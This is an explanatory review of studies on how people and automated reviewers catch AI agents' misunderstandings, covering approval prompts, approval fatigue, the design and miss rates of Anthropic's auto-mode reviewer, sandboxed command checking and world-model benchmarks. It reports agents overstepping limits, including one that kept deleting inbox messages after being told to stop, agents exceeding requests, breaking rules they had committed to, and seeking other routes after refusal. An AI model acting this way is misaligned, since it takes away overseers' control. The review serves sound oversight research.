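In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri's later article calls all 15 professional developers.) Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to find the correct program among five. The other four contained bugs made by GPT-3.5. One assistant showed all five programs immediately. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

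| | No tests | Accept or reject two tests | Supply the outputs of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly (%) | 40 | 84 | 64 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64 percent and the differences in time were not. The design favoured TiCoder somewhat, because the researchers had chosen tests that would remove one or two of the faulty programs. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which tests will do that.

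To test more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with software that answered every question based on the correct program. The results below come from the version in which the user only accepts or rejects tests. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short programming problems. The last column gives the share of problems for which the LLM wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts.

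| Model and problems | Correct with no answers (%) | After one answer (%) | After five answers (%) | At least one correct program in 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B, MBPP | 14.9 | 28.6 | 53.7 | 69.6 |
| text-davinci-003, MBPP | 49.2 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 89.0 |

One answer added 14 to 19 points in these examples. These models are long out of date, and a current model would have less room to improve on such short problems. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 45.97 points after five answers, doesn't match its detailed results. Those show an average gain of about 33 points even when the user supplies missing outputs, which worked better than accepting and rejecting alone.

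The last column is an upper limit, because TiCoder can only choose among programs the LLM has already written. If all 100 programs delete the manager's reports, none of her answers can lead TiCoder to a correct one, though a test with "deleted" as the expected output might alert her to the problem.

The simulated users were also ideal. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that access to the correct program settles questions a real user might find ambiguous. Fakhoury and colleagues themselves describe the gains as an upper bound.

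### Restating the program instead of the request

TiCoder's users could read at least a line of code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a restatement designed for people who can't. In its spreadsheet tool, a user types a request such as "Create a new column with the year". An LLM writes Python code, and the tool runs it and shows the result. The tool also translates the code back into English in a consistent format. The user can edit this English and submit it as a new request.

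The translation starts from the code, so it describes what the program does rather than what the LLM took the request to mean. If an agent misread "old" only while writing its program, it could still paraphrase the manager's request perfectly, but a translation of the program would contain the mistake.

In Liu and colleagues' method, the translation has to work as a command that produces the same action again, whereas an explanation can summarise or use a diagram. For the shared folder, the translation might read "select the files with a date before 1 January; delete the selected files". The manager could change "delete" to "move to the archive" and send the edited command back to the agent. She would also learn how much detail the agent needs next time.

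The researchers gave 24 participants either the tool or another version that offered general guidance on how to phrase requests. People with the translated code recovered better when the system failed and felt more confident and in control. This is evidence that the translations helped people use the tool, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a wrong translation.

*claimcheck* (2026) checks whether a formal specification that an LLM wrote from a request matches that request. One model translates the specification into English without access to the request, because otherwise it might describe what was requested instead of what the specification says. A second model, without access to the specification, compares the translation with the request and lists any differences. The accompanying benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements with known labels. The comparison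 can't detect requirements the user left out of the request, such as the auditors' need for the reports if the manager never mentioned it.

It helps to confirm a long specification one piece at a time. *nl2spec* (2023) translates English into formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It links each fragment of a formula to the words it came from, and the user can add, edit or delete a fragment without rewriting the rest.

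Suppose the manager adds "don't remove a report from the folder until it is in the archive". Write r for "the agent removes the report" and a for "the report is in the archive". There are two common ways to translate the sentence:

- ¬r U a: the agent doesn't remove the report before it is in the archive, and the report must get there eventually.
- ¬r W a: the agent doesn't remove the report before it is in the archive, but the report may never get there.

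An agent that does nothing satisfies the W version but not the U version. If the tool shows that U or W came from the word "until", the manager can decide whether she meant to order the archiving or only to forbid early removal. She would need the difference explained in English, and a wrong choice would be hard to spot in a finished formula.

### Specifications that allow too much

Experts also miss gaps. Lahiri describes a specification written by GPT-4 for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies it, because the specification used "if" where it needed "if and only if".

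Automated checks found this by testing the specification on altered results. Someone supplies a correct result, and software alters it in ways that should make it wrong. The specification's completeness is the share of these altered results that it rejects.

The manager could do the same with her 17 reports. In the correct result, last year's 14 are in the archive and this year's 3 are in the folder. The table shows how three versions of her rule handle three changes to that result.

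| Rule | One of last year's reports stays behind | One of this year's reports goes to the archive | One of this year's reports disappears | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only last year's reports go to the archive | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | 1/3 |
| A report goes to the archive if and only if it is from last year | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 2/3 |
| The same, and every report still exists | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 3/3 |

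The last rule has a perfect score, but it would also accept a result in which the agent copies last year's reports to the archive and leaves the originals, so the folder is as untidy as before. The test didn't include that change, so it didn't affect the score. Adding more changes helps, but a person or program has to come up with them, and according to Lahiri, only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

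### When a confirmed restatement misleads

An agent may restate its instructions completely and correctly and still not follow them. Fakhoury and colleagues put all of HumanEval's grading tests into GPT-4-32k's instructions and told it to write programs that passed them, but about 30 percent of the programs still failed. TiCoder's filter avoids this problem by running the tests and discarding any program that fails. Similarly, a harness could block the agent from touching any file outside the list the manager approved.

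Some evidence suggests that agents usually carry out a decision they have just stated. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated conclusions with their actions. When software extracted the conclusions from free text, they seemed to differ from the actions in 26.4 percent of cases for one model, Haiku, and 22.0 percent for another, Flash-Lite. Most of these mismatches were extraction errors, often because the software picked out an option the agent had mentioned but rejected. When the agents put their decision in a labelled field, the rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent. A manager skimming a long plan could also mistake a rejected option for the decision, so she should ask the agent to state its decision on a separate line.

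Those agents acted immediately after stating a decision. A plan for an afternoon's work covers many steps, and the agent may change course when it meets something unexpected. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between plan and action the plan declaration–execution gap.

General promises are even less useful than plans. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents about their commitment to a set of rules, then pressured them to break those rules. Every model expressed strong commitment in every condition, but the agents still broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model, so the promises were useless for predicting which runs would go wrong. The researchers suggest that asking agents to recall the rule for a specific situation might work better, but they didn't test this. Even an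 agent that recalls the rule correctly could misapply it, as the models did with concepts they had defined correctly.

The person still has to judge whether the restatement is correct. One task in Fakhoury and colleagues' study was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant accepted 0 when the assistant proposed it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. Participants did reject the wrong outputs they saw in another task, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

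Judging a test wrongly can be worse than not judging it at all. If a TiCoder user rejects a correct test, the filter removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip tests they are unsure about.

Judging a restatement also takes work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that when an agent writes tests along with its code, users have to check whether the tests capture their intent as well as checking the code, which shifts their effort rather than reducing it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which had business users check plain-language descriptions of programs, suggests that diagrams might suit people without technical training better. Even a restatement as plain as a list of file names can be hard to judge. If one of the 14 files on the manager's list is a signed original called "Q3_final_v2",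 she will catch it only if she recognises the name.

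## How well people catch misunderstandings when they approve plans and actions

Approving a plan or an action, like confirming a restatement, protects the manager only if she notices what is wrong. In the studies below, people stopped about 5 to 60 percent of bad actions, depending partly on what they saw and how often the agent had already asked for approval.

### Plans, single actions and work under way

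A manager can approve a plan before the agent starts, approve individual actions as the agent proposes them, or watch the work and interrupt it. An approval prompt is a request to accept or reject one action before it runs.

| What she checks | What she might see | What she could catch | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Find last year's reports, delete them, check that the folder opens" | The agent misread "clear out" | Which files it will pick, and any later change of course |
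| One action | "python3 tidy.py" | Little, unless she knows what is in the script | That the script deletes files, and that the folder is live |
| Work under way | Six of the 14 reports have gone | Almost any error with a visible effect | The chance to save those six |

The plan is the best place to catch a misread instruction, because it shows what the agent is trying to do. A request to approve a single action could expose a false belief about the environment, but most of these requests show too little for that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on one line.

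*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and concludes that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

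Interrupting only helps if the agent stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the agent's context, whereas a harness can block an action until someone approves it.

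### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, known as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

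The 97 percent figure can't prove this on its own. Users would also approve 97 percent of prompts if three in 100 should have been rejected and they rejected exactly those three. Users' settings are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

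The 39 percent figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many misunderstandings they catch. A user may reject a plan because Claude misread the request, or because seeing the plan written out gave them a better idea.

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published totals give the full breakdown:

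| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to plant the commands. If testers who approved prompts faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing one, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

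Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. A month earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Simon Willison in an interview that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer" and promised that evaluations would follow (Willison, 2026). She may have seen the results by then, but the company had a conclusion to defend when it released them. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the test.

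The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, and 86 percent of them still approved the command.

The main weakness for studying misunderstandings is that a clearly dangerous command is wrong whatever the task, whereas an agent that misreads "clear out" proposes something that looks normal for a tidying job. To catch the mistake, the manager has to compare the action with what she wanted. This could be harder than spotting an alarming command, but it could also be easier, because she knows what she wanted, while a paid tester has only a task description.

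### Actions that go beyond the request

Yan's own experiment comes closer to testing this. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

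Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions. That detection rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Yan's participants saw clearer prompts and only 18 of them. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole set, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in.

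Some participants may also have noticed the overreach and liked it. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68 percent.

For another group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions, so these participants decided on only ten actions, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful in such a short session.

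The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of overreach, though they felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan preregistered the study but added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan, the sole author, had no access to an ethics board.

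### Reading a plan and believing it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can repair an agent's plans and actions. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. One group could edit the plan before the assistant started, a second could correct each action as the assistant worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

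The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | What was wrong | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Trip to Japan | Good plan, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Setting alarms | Nothing in the plan | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
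| All six tasks | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Participants repaired some of the errors, but most of the faulty runs still failed. Editing also damaged good plans, as in the alarm task. Across all six tasks, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Taking part increased participants' mental load and lowered their confidence.

The researchers had expected involvement to teach people when to trust the agent. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted the answer as calibrated if people trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. In each of the four groups, about half the answers were calibrated. Trust in the results was calibrated 64 to 66 percent of the time, again with no significant difference between the groups. The currency plan never worked unedited, yet only 11 and 20 percent of people in the two groups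 that couldn't edit it distrusted it. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The measure is harsh in places. The credit card plan counted as imperfect, so participants who trusted it were marked down, even though it led to the correct outcome in 78 percent of runs without human help. The currency plan included both of the requested exchanges, but the software turned each main step into a single action and so dropped one of them. Checking the plan against the request would not have revealed this fault. Participants had to remember the one-action rule from a tutorial and apply it. This is better evidence of how well people spot faults in an agent's workings than of whether they would notice that it had misunderstood them.

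A current model's better plans would leave users with fewer faults to repair, but as many chances to spoil a good plan.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's trust did follow the quality of the plans. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program that was always right, and others came from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time. Before learning whether each plan worked, participants gave the conventional planner an average trust rating of 5.68 out of 7 and GPT-4o 3.97. They judged 76 percent of GPT-4o's plans correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These puzzles have a known start, a known goal and a few rules, so a careful person can trace every move, which the office manager can't do with a plan that says "find the old reports".

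Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 88 percent. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and used them to tell participants whether the plan was right before they decided. An agent explaining its own faulty plan would presumably say that it works. When participants could instead have GPT-4o rewrite part of a plan, their accuracy fell to 69 percent while their trust rose slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one. If so, a revised plan needs to be checked as closely as the original.

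### The case for an automated reviewer

If people miss most of the bad commands they are asked to approve, software might do better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. It doesn't see the output of the agent's tools either, because that text could contain planted instructions. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions before blocking or allowing them. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

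In the tester study, the reviewer's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. Having a tester check every command as well would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. In a test from March 2026, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

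The reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, missing 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while working for Anthropic's staff. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not given permission to overwrite the project's history.

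That is a misunderstanding of the instruction, and the office manager's "clear out" could cause the same one. The reviewer can't apply a limit she never wrote down. Anthropic tries to compensate by having the reviewer treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the reviewer should block it from deleting the shared copies, because the user may have meant only the local ones. Still, Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents exceeded deliberately ambiguous requests. The reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, so it would not stop an agent from rewriting the wrong file.

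An automated reviewer may also share the agent's false beliefs about the environment. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss "make clean", a command that usually removes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command removes, and in one of their two examples it deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether it will do this.

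Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records the effects. A model then compares those effects with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command hid a harmful tool, each paired with a safe version using the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3 percent for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1 percent of the safe versions. Anthropic's auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its score may not match the actual product's. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as a sent email, so it keeps outside connections switched off.

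Handing approval to software also gives people fewer chances to notice an error. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An agent that misread the request at the start can do a lot of wrong work in that time, even if every action is safe.

### Fewer prompts that show more

The drop from 17 to 5 percent is a reason to show people fewer prompts, but Yan's results suggest that cutting the number isn't enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts reduced successful attacks only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. The simulation assumes fatigue rather than measuring it, so it supports the reasoning behind the advice but not any particular number of prompts.

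As with clarifying questions, the approval prompts most worth keeping come just before an irreversible step. They are still needed after a person has approved the plan. In the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent made an error later when it chose an itinerary. In their study, He and colleagues found that user involvement during the work helped more consistently than involvement in planning.

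A prompt should also state the action's consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. Instead of "python3 tidy.py", the manager might read "Permanently delete 14 reports from the live shared folder, including one signed original. There is no backup." Yan's fairly high detection rate and Caper's results both favour this design, but neither study showed people the same actions with and without the consequences, and Caper's approver was a model. The wording has to come from a dry run or a check of the folder. If the agent writes it from memory and believes the folder is a copy, the prompt will contain the same mistake.

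These choices allow an automated reviewer to handle routine actions while a person decides the few that matter most. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A manager who sees one clear prompt in an afternoon may well do better than a tester on their fiftieth, though none of these studies measured that.

How she refuses also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. If she only clicks "reject", the agent may still treat removing the reports as her goal and find another way to do it. Answering "No, move them to the archive" stops the deletion and corrects the misreading.

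## Testing what an agent knows about its environment

The agent, or whatever software writes the approval prompt, must be right about a folder for the prompt to warn the manager that the folder is live and has no backup. Before giving the agent any work, she could test its knowledge by asking it questions about the folder, having it predict what an action would do, or putting it in an unfamiliar environment to see whether it can work out the rules.

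### State and dynamics

Knowing the state means knowing how things are now, such as which reports are in the folder and whether the folder is a copy. Knowing the dynamics means knowing how things change, either on their own or because the agent acts. An agent that knows the dynamics of the manager's folder can predict what will happen to her colleagues' links when it moves a report, and whether the backup will still hold a deleted report next week.

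An agent can have either kind of knowledge without the other, and it acquires them in different ways. It could learn whether the folder is a copy by checking the folder's settings, but to learn whether links still work after a move, it would have to move a test file and try the links.

Success at the task is weak evidence of either kind of knowledge. An agent that wrongly expected links to survive a move would archive the old reports without trouble if nobody had linked to them, and it would keep its false belief. An agent with accurate beliefs can also fail because it plans badly. Researchers have therefore built tests that score knowledge separately from task success.

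### A quiz after the work

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, describe Task2Quiz, which gives an agent jobs to do in a text adventure and then quizzes it about the place. The adventures run on TextWorld, software that describes rooms in words and accepts typed commands. A program builds each world, so it has a complete record of where everything is. The test works as follows:

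1. The program lays out rooms and objects, locks 40 percent of the doors or containers, and adds useless keys and other distractions.
2. It lists every room and object the agent could reach and writes a candidate task for each, such as fetching an apple from the kitchen.
3. It picks the task whose solution covers the most of that list, then the task that adds the most of what remains, and so on until the chosen tasks cover everything. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms.
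4. The agent attempts the chosen tasks, starting each one in a fresh copy of the world.
5. The program turns its recorded facts into questions. The fact that the apple is in the kitchen becomes "Where is the apple?"
6. Each question has a condition, such as having entered the kitchen. If the agent met the condition, the right answer is the recorded fact. Otherwise the right answer is "non-answerable".
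7. The agent answers from its memory of the tasks, and the program marks the answers without a human or LLM judge.

The benchmark has 30 worlds with 3 to 20 rooms each, 224 tasks, and 1,967 questions. Location questions ask where something is, connectivity questions ask whether a route links two places, and direction questions ask which way one place lies from another. Matching questions ask which key fits which lock. Property questions ask about conditions such as whether something is locked, which the agent may discover only by trying to open it.

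Nearly all of this is knowledge of the state. Matching comes closest to dynamics, since it concerns what will happen when the agent tries a key. The questions are also about the world at the start of the game, so they don't test whether the agent kept track of the changes it made.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68.75 | 63.84 | 61.16 | 34.38 |
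| Whole quiz | 50.23 | 54.25 | 52.41 | 58.55 |
| Location | 62.52 | 68.41 | 62.85 | 63.38 |
| Connectivity | 51.66 | 59.48 | 56.40 | 69.87 |
| Direction | 45.68 | 53.09 | 53.33 | 58.90 |
| Matching | 43.53 | 49.41 | 38.24 | 44.30 |
| Properties | 35.93 | 27.58 | 35.65 | 43.65 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor indicator of what an agent knows. GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest and had the highest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small worlds and far fewer in the large ones, but its quiz score stayed fairly level.

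The quiz also tests spatial knowledge an agent has gained by exploring. All four models did better on questions about location than on questions about direction. An agent can learn where an apple is by looking at one room, but it may have to combine several moves to work out which direction the kitchen is from the bedroom.

### Credit for rooms never visited

The adjusted answer key exists for a good reason. Without it, an agent would lose marks for facts it had no chance to see, and a low score could mean either poor memory or little exploration. But the adjustment makes it hard to compare agents that saw different amounts of the world. Let a be the share of questions that an agent's exploration made answerable, k its accuracy on those questions and u its accuracy on the rest. Then

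quiz score = a × k + (1 − a) × u

An agent that stood still in the first room and answered "non-answerable" to every question would score nearly 100 percent in a large world. In a less extreme hypothetical case, a bold agent explores enough to make 80 percent of the questions answerable. It gets 55 percent of those right and 40 percent of the rest, for a score of 52. A timid agent makes only 40 percent of the questions answerable. It gets 45 percent of those right and 70 percent of the rest, for a score of 60. The timid agent scores higher even though it knows only 18 of every 100 facts, compared with 44 for the bold agent.

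Something similar probably explains much of Qwen3-32B's lead. It beat GPT-5.1 by less than one point on location and on matching, but by 18 points on connectivity and 13 on direction. Liu and colleagues report that models often got those last two kinds of question right by answering "non-answerable" after missing the relevant rooms. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the add-on memory system A-MEM, its task completion fell to 18.3 percent and its quiz score rose to 60.29 percent, the highest in the study. This fits that explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial because an agent can fail a task and still see a lot of its environment.

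The same effect may help explain why GLM-4.6's quiz score held up in large worlds. An agent that gets stuck behind a locked door early in a 20-room house leaves many questions unanswerable.

Liu and colleagues blame low scores on property questions mainly on a lack of exploration. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that hasn't explored something, such as the box, can still earn the mark by saying so. Models did badly on property questions whether or not they had met the conditions, so they must also have claimed to know things they had never checked. This is the more worrying fault in an office, where an agent that guesses a folder is a copy may start deleting it instead of admitting it doesn't know and checking.

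Testing whether an agent recognises what it hasn't seen is still worthwhile. Two separate scores would make the results clearer: the share of all facts the agent gets right, and the share of unseen facts about which it admits ignorance. Readers can't tell from a single total whether Qwen3-32B knew more about these worlds than GPT-5.1.

### Exploring first, then facing a changed world

A quiz is less suited to testing knowledge of an environment's dynamics, since an agent may be able to use a rule it can't put into words. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, which tests whether an agent knows the rules by making it use them. WorldTest scores only whether the agent succeeds, and doesn't try to reconstruct the agent's world model from its choices.

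WorldTest has two phases. In the first, the agent explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset the world to its starting state. It knows what kind of test will follow but not the details. In the second phase, it faces a problem in a version of the world that may have new rules or a hidden region. Because exploration offered no reward, the agent can't pass by repeating a routine that earned one.

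AutumnBench puts this into practice with 43 worlds, each a small grid of coloured cells. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. Each world comes with three problems:

- **Hidden frames.** The agent watches a sequence with part of the grid covered and chooses which of six pictures shows what is under the cover at the end.
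- **Changed rules.** One rule changes while the agent is acting. It has to report the moment of the change, with partial credit for being late and none for being early.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without the option of resetting.

In the manager's office, a rule change might be that the archive starts deleting files after 30 days. An agent that has learned how the archive normally works should notice that something is different.

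The hidden-frame problems also test spatial understanding, because the agent has to work out where objects moved while out of sight. Guessing would score about 17 percent. The table gives results for four of the models tested.

| Model | Hidden frames (%) | Changed rules (%) | Planning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
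| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

The researchers report a human score of 90.2 percent, from 517 paid participants. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores rather than the average, because they thought many participants hadn't tried hard. As a result, the human score on a pass-or-fail problem is a full mark even if only 5 of the 20 solved it. Twenty people guessing at random on a hidden-frame problem would earn that mark nearly a quarter of the time. The models had one attempt at each problem. People probably did do much better than the models, but the gap between 90.2 and 39.9 percent overstates their advantage.

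An agent can also solve some planning problems with little understanding, even in a benchmark designed to separate knowledge from success. Warrier and colleagues ran an agent that pressed buttons at random for up to 1,000 steps. It reached the goal about 40 percent of the time on average, and every time in nine of the worlds. That average is higher than o3's planning score, though o3 may have taken far fewer steps.

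The way the models explored is more informative than the totals. About a quarter of people's distinct actions were resetting the world or waiting to see what would happen, compared with less than 7 percent for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat most of what they had just done, as someone would to test the effect of changing one thing. The models repeated much less.

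In one of the worlds with chance events, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue square move, and concluded that the keys moved it only sideways and in the opposite direction. During the test, the square moved up and down when nobody had pressed a key. If Claude had waited a few turns during exploration, it might have seen that the keys weren't moving the square. The researchers found that models often noticed such contradictions during the test but still based their answers on the old rule.

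Too little exploration can't explain all the failures. The researchers measured the share of each world's rules that an agent triggered at least once. People averaged 92.5 percent and o3 averaged 78.4 percent, so o3 had seen most of the rules in action, yet it then scored 27.5 percent in those worlds. Within each model, triggering more rules correlated only moderately with higher scores.

Not knowing the rules can't explain all of them either. Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent with access to the programs behind the worlds, and it still did much worse than people on all three kinds of problem. That agent had the rules available but failed to reason or plan well with them. A high score on AutumnBench is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent has learned the rules, at least where random play would fail, but a low score has several possible causes.

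### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade, turn-based games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid and some controls but gets no rules or goal, and has to work out over several levels what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

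ARC Prize says people can solve 100 percent of the games, on the basis that at least two people without special training have solved each one. An individual usually does worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

The best model scored 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that also scored below half a percent. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing how it fitted into the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one control rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint,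 but it never used the two together to turn the bucket and paint the target.

Another recording shows how success can hide a false belief about how an environment works. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions while thinking that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. The second level required the character to push shapes into place, and Opus kept its mistaken theory and never recovered.

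Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent for Astra in September, both with the standard harness. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness.

Astra's notes suggest that it was working from the rules of each game. It recorded objects, positions, the effects of controls and sequences of planned moves in a shorthand of its own. In a further setup that let it run code, it wrote programs to model the guards' patrols in a maze and another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. A tester can read and run such programs, so they are much better evidence than a win of what the agent believes about the game's dynamics. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person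 on 96 percent of levels, which would be unlikely with blind trial and error.

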